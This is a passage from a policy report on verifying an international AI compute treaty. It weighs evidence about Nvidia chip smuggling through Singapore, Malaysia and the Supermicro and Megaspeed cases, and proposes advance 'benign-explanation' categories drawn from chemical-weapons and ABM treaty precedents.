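| Singapore | 23.7 | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| All others | 7.9 | 4.4 |

The new figures support Tan's explanation. Customers headquartered in Singapore account for at most the $4.4 billion in the last row, so at least four-fifths of the money billed in Singapore came from companies based elsewhere.

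But China's total also rose by $7.9 billion, or 46 per cent, although no chips moved. An accuser could present this as evidence of hidden sales to China. It could equally reflect Chinese companies that paid through foreign offices for products they were allowed to buy, or Chinese manufacturers that built Nvidia chips into machines for customers abroad. The tables do not separate these possibilities. Classifying sales by headquarters can also mislead about where the end customers are. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

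### Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its researchers modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company outside China, order large quantities directly from server makers or chip companies, and divert some of the chips. The researchers used known cases to choose plausible ranges for inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They then ran a simulation that drew values from those ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible totals.

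CNAS's median also helps show how little the Singapore figure proves. At $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion. If smugglers had bought all of them through a company in Singapore, those purchases would account for only about 15 per cent of what Nvidia billed there that year. At the upper end of CNAS's range, the share would be much larger.

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute. It is almost five times CNAS's figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI's total covers two years and counts each newer, faster chip as more than one H100. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled.

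Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways and blended the results. The first starts with public allegations that chips left the legal supply chain, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 per cent of this comes from two cases, the servers that Supermicro employees allegedly diverted and the chips missing at Megaspeed. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers got there, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also applies a general discount, counting only about 80 per cent of the reported amount, to allow for false or overstated reports.

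Epoch AI also has to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists detected about 25 per cent of the total, basing this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier shipments. The 80 and 25 per cent figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured either for chips.

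A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on them. Taking the midpoint for each of the two big cases reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000, and the general discount reduces that to 153,000. The total is about 610,000 if that is a quarter of the true amount, 1.5 million if it is a tenth, and 190,000 if it is four-fifths. Epoch AI's full simulation of this route gives a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the spread could come from the detection rate alone. Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for that rate, 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote.

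The other method starts with sellers inside China. Epoch AI estimates that there were 38 to 150 of them in 2024 and that each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It multiplies the two numbers and adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, which gives a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

The two routes give similar totals, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent because five cases appear on both lists. Epoch AI also borrowed much of the seller calculation from CNAS, so the agreement between the two organisations is weaker confirmation than it seems.

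A treaty body that wanted to account for every chip would care more about the width of the range than the median. Epoch AI's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and less than 1 per cent of that number would be enough for a training run above 10^26 FLOP. The records therefore could not rule out a secret run, and they would not be evidence of one either. Smuggling breaks American export law, but the reference treaty does not forbid owning chips, and most smuggled chips could be running chatbots.

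### When the law changes

Whether a chip shipment counts as smuggling can depend on when it was sent and which country's law applies. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip popular in China, to comply with American export rules, but the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for it in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. An unlicensed shipment of H20s to Shanghai that was legal in March would therefore have been smuggling in May. Epoch AI notes that selling US-restricted chips is legal inside China, which helps explain why CNAS researchers could find 132 advertisements for them on three Chinese marketplaces.

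Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader set of chip rules, which left it unclear for a year whether Chinese companies could buy advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, but did not define the term. Someone who bought chips for a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in 2025 may have broken the law while believing the purchase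 was legal.

A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could generally rent them in Malaysia, subject to sanctions and limits on certain uses. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. Epoch AI therefore left these rentals out of its smuggling total.

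That changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Smaller amounts need no licence, and BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

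The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. American-owned companies are exempt if BIS receives the required reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. These reports should give American officials a better record of where some of the chips go.

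"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is normally a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company must combine the totals for data centres it has linked to work as one, and that the rule also covers a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a data centre could break the American rule without coming near the threshold in a treaty.

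Customs records are of little use for enforcing the rental limit, because the chips don't cross a border when a customer in China uses them remotely. An investigator would need rental contracts, evidence of who owns the customer and, if the operator claimed the recommender exemption, some way to check what the chips were running. If analysts began counting unlicensed rentals as violations, their totals could jump without any change in behaviour.

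The date of a rental may not settle whether it was legal. Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule existed. An accuser could cite those assertions to call a 2025 rental a violation, and the accused could respond with BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014.

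## How have the allegations of Nvidia chip smuggling through Southeast Asia held up?

By December 2026, few people still disputed that smugglers take restricted Nvidia chips to China, often through Southeast Asia. A contractor had pleaded guilty to taking part. Nvidia's chief executive, who had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, had conceded to the US Senate that smuggling happens. The more specific allegations, about which companies were involved and how many chips reached China, were mostly unproved. Four of them, all about events between 2023 and 2025, received the most attention.

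| Allegation | Main accusers | Main evidence | Innocent explanation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore companies lied to server makers | Singapore police | Messages to suppliers, onward sales | The buyers would use or lease the servers themselves | Charges against five people and six companies; final destination unknown |
| DeepSeek used restricted chips | US officials, an American executive | Estimates, undisclosed intelligence | It used chips that were legal when sold | Unresolved |
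| A Supermicro co-founder diverted servers | US prosecutors | Messages, video of dummy servers | A Southeast Asian company was the real user | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed diverted processors | Journalists, a senator, the US government | Import records, unopened boxes | The company says it obeyed the law | On a US blacklist; no reported criminal charges |

### Servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia

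The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers bought from American and Taiwanese manufacturers. The main charge, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), is that managers of the Aperia Group, a local technology business, falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user. They allegedly did this from November 2023 to February 2025. The third man, who was not part of Aperia, allegedly told Supermicro that a firm called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out.

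Prosecutors charged Aperia's finance chief in April 2026 and four companies in July. Police also seized or froze assets worth about 56 million Singapore dollars, and one house accounts for nearly all of that value. In November, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, a company director, and two more firms. Those two firms allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Shi faces 41 charges, apparently one for each transaction.

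These charges do not establish that any of the servers reached China. Chua reports that early investigations traced Dell and Supermicro servers from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the government did not know for certain whether they had gone farther. The contents are also uncertain, since the authorities said only that the servers "most likely" contained items under American export controls.

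Prosecutors can win without answering either question, because the alleged offence is lying to the supplier. A false statement about the end user is much stronger evidence of diversion than Singapore's large share of Nvidia's billing, which mostly had an innocent explanation. But a reseller might also lie just to get servers that were in short supply. If the court convicts Aperia's managers, the public will know that Aperia was not the end user but may still not know who was.

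If each of the 917 servers held eight H100s, they would contain about 7,300 chips. Working together at 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would need about 13 months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, said the company had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips, and Nvidia could legally sell it there until October 2023. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said on television without giving evidence that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which American law had barred from China since 2022.

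The research firm SemiAnalysis also put the figure at about 50,000, but for the whole family of chips that includes the H100. It thought these included about 10,000 H800s, a similar number of H100s and many H20s, which were then legal. Its estimate of restricted chips was therefore about a fifth of Wang's, although someone who saw only the two totals could think it had confirmed his claim.

Outsiders could at least check that DeepSeek's account was physically possible. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at six FLOP per weight per token. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. Finishing in that time would require the chips to run at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is reasonable.

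That check applies only to one training run. DeepSeek could have trained V3 exactly as it described and still have owned thousands of smuggled H100s that it used for experiments or customers. Its critics were mostly talking about the chips it owned, which its account of V3's training did not cover.

American officials later made more specific claims. In June 2025, one told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to obtain chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026, another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, a newer and more powerful type that the United States also restricts. Neither official published any proof. Neither the reported charges in Singapore nor the US Justice Department's account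 of the Supermicro case names DeepSeek as a recipient.

DeepSeek's V3 would not have broken a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because its training run used only about a thirtieth of that compute. A government that treated the alleged smuggling as proof of a forbidden run would therefore have been wrong, even if every chip had been smuggled.

### Supermicro: $2.5 billion or $510 million

On 19 March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The alleged scheme, as set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, worked as follows:

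1. Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use.
2. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1.
3. A freight company moved them into unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.
4. The defendants and Company-1 gave Supermicro's compliance staff false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

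News reports commonly described the case as the smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of chips or servers. According to the Justice Department, $2.5 billion is what Company-1 paid Supermicro for servers in 2024 and 2025. The only servers that prosecutors expressly say went to China were worth about $510 million, roughly a fifth of that total, and allegedly left between late April and mid-May 2025.

The true total may well be higher, since prosecutors call $510 million a minimum for those weeks alone and allege that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole scheme. But nobody has published a figure for the rest, and Company-1 may have kept some servers or sold them elsewhere. At $25,000 a chip, $510 million would buy about 20,000 chips and $2.5 billion would buy 100,000. If all were H100s, 20,000 chips would take nearly five months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 would take about a month.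 A treaty body that confused the two amounts would badly misjudge how quickly a secret run could finish.

The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, in a warehouse rented by Company-1 for a Supermicro audit there in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of the dummies later for a US Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. An inspector who counted the boxes and read the labels would have found that they matched the paperwork.

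Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea is the strongest support yet for any of the four allegations, though it establishes only Sun's own guilt. Liaw denies the charges, and *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives the trial date as March 2027. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators, according to *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026).

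Prosecutors have brought several similar cases. In one, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that a Chinese citizen and two Americans began conspiring in May 2023 to buy controlled servers from a California company and smuggle them through Thailand. By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, and took its current name in 2023. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Annabelle Liang, 2026). Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

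Import records list about 136,000 processors, and about 86,000 were catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is 37 per cent of the imports. At the average price implied by the import figures, the missing processors would have cost about $1.7 billion.

Some or all of the gap could have an innocent explanation. A cloud company may buy chips months before its buildings have the power to run them, and a catalogue of working machines would omit any still in boxes. Customs descriptions are also not always accurate enough for an exact count. However, Megaspeed could have disproved much of the allegation by showing someone the other 50,000 chips. On 12 November 2026 it said that an American law firm would make a full inventory of its processors and check its compliance with export law. That inventory could be good evidence if the firm tests the chips and publishes serial numbers,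 but much less useful if it gives only a total.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence that chips had been diverted. Under further questioning, he said that some boxes of chips had not been installed and that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then stopped shipments to Megaspeed.

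Boxes of uninstalled equipment are common in new data centres, so they prove little on their own. Reluctance to open them is more suspicious, although a cloud company might also be protecting a customer's equipment. Opening them matters because the boxes in the Supermicro case allegedly contained dummies. Nvidia's visits could have cleared Megaspeed of much of the suspicion only if the visitors had matched serial numbers to working chips.

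In October 2025 U.S. Senator Tom Cotton publicly asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed, whose former parent he called a "Chinese government-owned cloud company", according to swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025). The department had already opened an investigation in 2024, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement From Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes the steps that followed. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed together with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments have not published what the inspection found.

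### The serial numbers in Shanghai

The best public evidence that restricted chips reached China appeared in late November 2026, when Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Bloomberg had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, said it had traced the numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

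This is strong evidence because two separate sets of records agree. The match was also against Gigabyte's interests, since its shares fell by nearly 6 per cent that morning. Somebody could have copied real serial numbers into false documents, much as someone allegedly moved stickers in the Supermicro case, but it is hard to see why a Chinese company would invent evidence that it held contraband.

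The trace is weaker evidence against Megaspeed. Gigabyte did not name the Malaysian customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed was one of its customers, but shipping records show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says the executive left in August 2025, before the shipments. The 72 chips are also only about 0.14 per cent of the 50,000 in the gap.

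More may have been at the same site. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to the former executive had used up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment to raise money. The records listed much of it at the Shanghai data centre. Borrowers have reason to describe their equipment accurately to lenders, and they may not be thinking about American investigators when they do. However, the equipment may include chips that were legal in China, so the full $270 million should not be counted as smuggled goods.

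### What the blacklisting established

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything subject to US export rules, and the department will normally refuse. The listing covers companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

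The rule cites a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that this is not a finding that diversion occurred. The rule does not identify any diverted chips or sites they passed through. A company that had never diverted a chip could meet the "becoming involved" test if officials thought it likely to start.

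Liang reports that the filing also describes the companies as "acting contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States". This phrase refers to the legal category for the list, and the stated reason is still risk, though the wording sounds more like a finding about past conduct. A committee from several government departments made the decision, and the law did not require it to hear objections beforehand. This process may be a sensible way to stop suspicious sales quickly, since waiting for a criminal conviction could let thousands more chips leave. But if a treaty party presented such a listing as proof of cheating, it would be presenting only its own opinion.

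The timing suggests that publicity hurried the decision. The listing came seventeen months after the joint inspection in Singapore, but only six days after the Justice Department acknowledged in mid-November that Megaspeed had attracted a lot of public attention that week. However, the investigation had been under way for about a year or more when Senator Cotton's letter arrived, so officials did not invent their suspicions in response to the headlines. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its reputation.

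### Nvidia's denials

In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He added that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. But the alleged smugglers in the Supermicro case used a freight company, so they did not need to carry the hardware by hand.

Singapore had already charged three men when Huang said there was "no evidence". Prosecutors now say that $510 million worth of servers left for China in the weeks around his statement, and Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that same month. Huang may not have known about the servers or the records request. He testified in December 2026 that he learned only afterwards that Nvidia had stopped shipments to Megaspeed. He may therefore have honestly described what he had seen, but a chief executive can easily miss such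 evidence if nobody brings it to him.

In his testimony, Huang narrowed the denial. He accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but insisted that Nvidia's immediate partners, including Megaspeed, were not diverting them. That position will be hard to maintain if the case against Liaw succeeds, because he was a senior executive at Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips.

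Nvidia's denial of diversion is weak evidence, since widespread smuggling would strengthen the argument for tighter limits on its sales and the company therefore had a commercial interest in denying it. If a company would deny smuggling in 99 per cent of cases where there was none and 95 per cent of cases where there was some, an observer who began with a 30 per cent suspicion should lower it only to 29 per cent after a denial. The general counsel's decision to stop shipments was more informative, because Nvidia lost a large customer as a result.

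### How governments responded

Singapore has treated the allegations mainly as a threat to its reputation as a place to do business. It prosecuted people under its own fraud law and helped American agents inspect Megaspeed. After the blacklisting, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said investigations were continuing and that Singapore did not want companies to use it as "a conduit" around American controls.

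In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export or transit of high-performance American AI chips, and told companies to give at least 30 days' notice. This helps with chips that pass openly through a port, but it would do less against a shipper who used unmarked boxes and false papers, as in the alleged Supermicro scheme.

Beijing usually responds that Washington stretches the idea of national security and politicizes trade. It has also made an accusation against Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors", hidden features that could let outsiders track or disable them. Nvidia said they did not. As grounds for the accusation, the regulator cited American lawmakers' proposals to catch smugglers by putting location tracking in exported chips.

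Malaysia may suffer much of the economic harm. Three of the seven blacklisted companies are there, and since 19 November most shipments of advanced chips to the country have needed an American licence. Data-centre developers typically borrow to build and repay the loans from rent, so lenders now have to consider whether the chips will arrive and whether a Chinese-owned tenant may lawfully use them. That should make loans harder to get or more expensive, even for developers with no connection to smuggling. Developers with half-finished buildings face the greatest risk because they already owe money but have no tenants.

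### Which lessons apply to a treaty?

All four allegations concern American export rules, which China never accepted and which do not forbid its companies to train large models. The accused are companies and individuals, and the charges described here do not include any claim that the Chinese government directed the smuggling. Under the reference treaty, the same evidence would support only a first step in an accusation, because a state that secretly acquired 50,000 chips might be planning a secret training run or might have hidden the purchase because the United States would not sell them openly. While export controls remain in force, smugglers have reason to hide chips from American officials whatever they intend to compute, so concealment is weaker evidence of a treaty violation.

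The first public statements on both sides were unreliable. Nvidia's denial in May 2025 was wrong about smuggling in general. No public evidence has supported Wang's claim about 50,000 H100s, and many reports gave the full value of Company-1's purchases as the amount that went to China. Later evidence tended to confirm that smuggling was happening but left the quantities uncertain. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a treaty with a numerical threshold, because 5,000 hidden chips and 50,000 have very different implications.

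Many of these allegations gained support, but that does not show that accusations under a treaty would usually be right. Prosecutors generally choose cases they expect to win, and the allegations that become famous are often those that reporters found documents for. A government looking for a reason to leave a treaty would not have to choose its accusations so carefully.

Investigators also had unusual access. Singapore, which is friendly to the United States, let American agents in, and the server makers kept records that could be compared with what turned up elsewhere. But Gigabyte said no American official had contacted it by the time it announced its own trace. If the missing chips were in a rival's territory, inspectors would need that rival's permission to see them, as they did at Sverdlovsk.

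The investigations were also slow. Singapore police were still adding defendants 21 months after the first charges. Two years after the Commerce Department opened its investigation into Megaspeed, it had warned of a risk but announced no finding. By comparison, if the 50,000 missing processors were H100s working together, they could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

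## Which innocent explanations could a treaty recognise in advance?

In the chip-smuggling disputes, the accused usually offered an innocent explanation only after the accusation, and nobody had agreed beforehand what would prove it. Singapore, for example, could explain its large share of Nvidia's billing, but the explanation did not show where the chips were. The parties to an AI treaty could agree, before any dispute, on a list of common innocent explanations and the evidence each one requires. Such a list would make weak accusations easier to answer, but it would help less against a government that had carefully prepared a false explanation.

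### What the parties would have to agree on

A benign-explanation category is a class of innocent activity that the parties recognise in advance. To be useful in a dispute, it needs five parts:

1. The activity itself, described narrowly
2. The signs it produces that might look like a violation
3. The evidence that would confirm it
4. A size limit, above which the explanation no longer suffices
5. A review date

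The nearest published idea is a proposal by Scher and Thiergart to record "signatures" of permitted work. An operator runs one of its usual jobs while an inspector reads the code and measures the chips' power use and network traffic. After that, the inspector only checks that new readings stay close to the recorded ones, and asks to see the code again if they drift or the operator's usual work changes. This covers every part except the size limit, although a change in the work, rather than a set date, prompts the review.

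The evidence has to concern what a site does, not what its owner intends. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that nobody can verify a claim about intent, only its observable consequences. A treaty could therefore recognise an explanation such as "these chips run these programs, which leave these records", but not "we use these chips for medicine". The parties also have to arrange the evidence beforehand because, as the same initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) reports, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools.

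### Exemption or presumption

A full exemption puts an activity outside the treaty's rules. Under a presumption of innocence, which is weaker, the other parties accept the explanation once the accused produces the agreed evidence, but they can reopen the matter if contrary evidence appears.

Exemptions suit activities that are too small to break the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a much stricter treaty than Daley's. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP but let owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about 500 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so under the reference treaty it would hardly matter what they were doing. But 10,000 such clusters could do it in 18 days if they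 were connected well enough. The draft therefore forbids owners from linking exempt clusters into larger ones or moving them to avoid monitoring.

A presumption is better than an exemption for large activities that could hide a violation. If commercial inference were exempt, a government could call any training site an inference site and refuse further questions. Under a presumption, an accuser could still question the site, but it would need new evidence. Suppose a company has proved that a product launch raised its site's power use. The rise would have happened with or without a secret training run, so its likelihood ratio is now about 1, and repeating the accusation adds no evidence of a violation.

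Scher and colleagues use both devices for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Their draft treaty's technical body could let such work exceed the ban's limits under supervision, or presume approval for smaller runs. These provisions cover permission to start a run, not how to interpret evidence afterwards. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This spares the accuser from proving intent, but it would be harsh on a company that lacked authorisation only because it had filed the wrong form.

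### Permitted purposes for poisons

The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for one of the "purposes not prohibited" and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* lists four groups of these purposes: peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

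The rule on types and quantities covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, and it gives other states something to check besides the owner's word. The U.S. government's example is that nerve gas cannot be for capturing escaped prisoners, even if the police claim it is. The convention also sets some exact limits. A plant that makes a suspect chemical as an unavoidable by-product does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical is no more than 3 per cent of its output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

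However, the general rule does not give a figure for a reasonable quantity. Two governments can agree that a chemical has a medical use and still disagree about how much of it a country's hospitals need. They could likewise disagree about how many chips a chatbot company needs.

### Permitted purposes for radars

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty exempted some radars from a size limit without specifying how a state would prove that a radar qualified. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) limited the size of certain radars outside permitted locations. A radar's average power in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, could not exceed three million. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt at any size, and the Soviet Union later used this exemption as its excuse for the Krasnoyarsk radar.

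The parties did better with the treaty's phrase "tested in an ABM mode". The American delegation offered its own definition in 1972, but the two governments did not agree on one until the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* (1978). A radar met this definition if, for example, it tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it. The American commissioner added in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) that a missile might pass through a radar's field of view, which alone gave neither side grounds to allege a test. This is very close to a benign-explanation category, because it identifies a suspicious sign and the innocent event that can cause it. Doubtful cases went back to the commission, which could settle them only if both sides agreed.

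In the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), the parties added an excuse for emergencies. Each side had promised not to operate air defences at a test range during certain missile launches. If an unidentified aircraft forced one side to operate them, that side had 30 days to describe what had happened. Any further information was voluntary, so the other side might have had only the description to judge by.

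In the 1972 statements, the parties also left future technology for later discussion, without making clear what they could develop and test in the meantime. This gave each side a text to cite in the argument over American missile-defence projects that used newer technology. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the projects were fully consistent with the treaty, while supporters of a stricter reading thought the treaty banned some of the testing.

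### Seven categories for AI

The table applies the five-part form to the reference treaty, with an assumed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The limits and review periods are illustrative and do not come from any published proposal.

| Activity | Suspicious signs | Confirming evidence | Size limit | Effect | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial inference | High or rising power at a large site | Customer traffic that matches metered power | Unexplained power could not reach the threshold within a year | Presumption | 6 months |
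| Scientific computing | Long, steady or rhythmic load | Job logs; reruns of random samples | Same as for inference | Presumption | 1 year |
| Small fine-tuning runs | Power rhythm typical of training | Run logs; identity of the starting model | 10^25 FLOP a year for each starting model | Exemption | 6 months |
| Safety evaluations | Heavy use of an unreleased model; short training runs to draw out its abilities | Test plan filed beforehand; outside evaluator | 10^24 FLOP of training per evaluation | Presumption | 6 months |
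| Equipment testing | Full power before any customers arrive | Dated installation records; load that ends on schedule | Too short to reach the threshold at full speed | Exemption | 1 year |
| Spare-chip stocks | More chips bought than installed | Serial numbers; seals; tests of random chips | 2 per cent of installed chips | Presumption | 1 year |
| Central billing offices | Sales to a country far above deliveries | Delivery records; serial numbers at the destination | 1,000 chips without a confirmed location | Presumption | 1 year |

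Some rows adapt published ideas. Scher and Thiergart propose signatures for inference and reruns of declared work. Scher and colleagues provide for safety evaluations and set a separate limit on further training of existing models, at a tenth of their main limit. This report uses the same ratio for fine-tuning. The rows on equipment testing and billing offices have no published basis.

The fine-tuning row would protect a hospital that spends 2 × 10^23 FLOP adapting a model already just below the threshold. But a laboratory could also train a model almost to the threshold without declaring it, then add another tenth to its compute through exempt fine-tuning.

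A treaty should limit equipment testing by FLOP rather than by days, because larger sites can do more computation in the same time. A week-long test at a 100-megawatt site of H100s could not hide a run above 10^26 FLOP, but a 1,000-megawatt site at full theoretical speed could reach that total in about 20 hours.

The allowance for spare chips is the most doubtful entry. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so a 2 per cent allowance would cover about 400,000. If those were all H100s working together, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a week. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes no allowance for spares, and counts even broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

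### A product launch

Suppose a 100-megawatt site has been drawing 40 megawatts, all of it accounted for, and then jumps to 90 within a week. A rival's satellite shows many more cooling fans turning. The company says it has launched a popular new assistant.

The launch announcement proves little, since a company could time a real launch to cover a secret training run. Comparing two meters, one for the site's power and one for the text entering and leaving it, would give better evidence. Suppose inspectors recorded the assistant's signature before the launch and found that it uses two joules of electricity per token. An extra 50 megawatts is 50 million joules per second, so the assistant would have to handle 25 million tokens per second, or about 2.2 trillion a day, to account for the whole rise.

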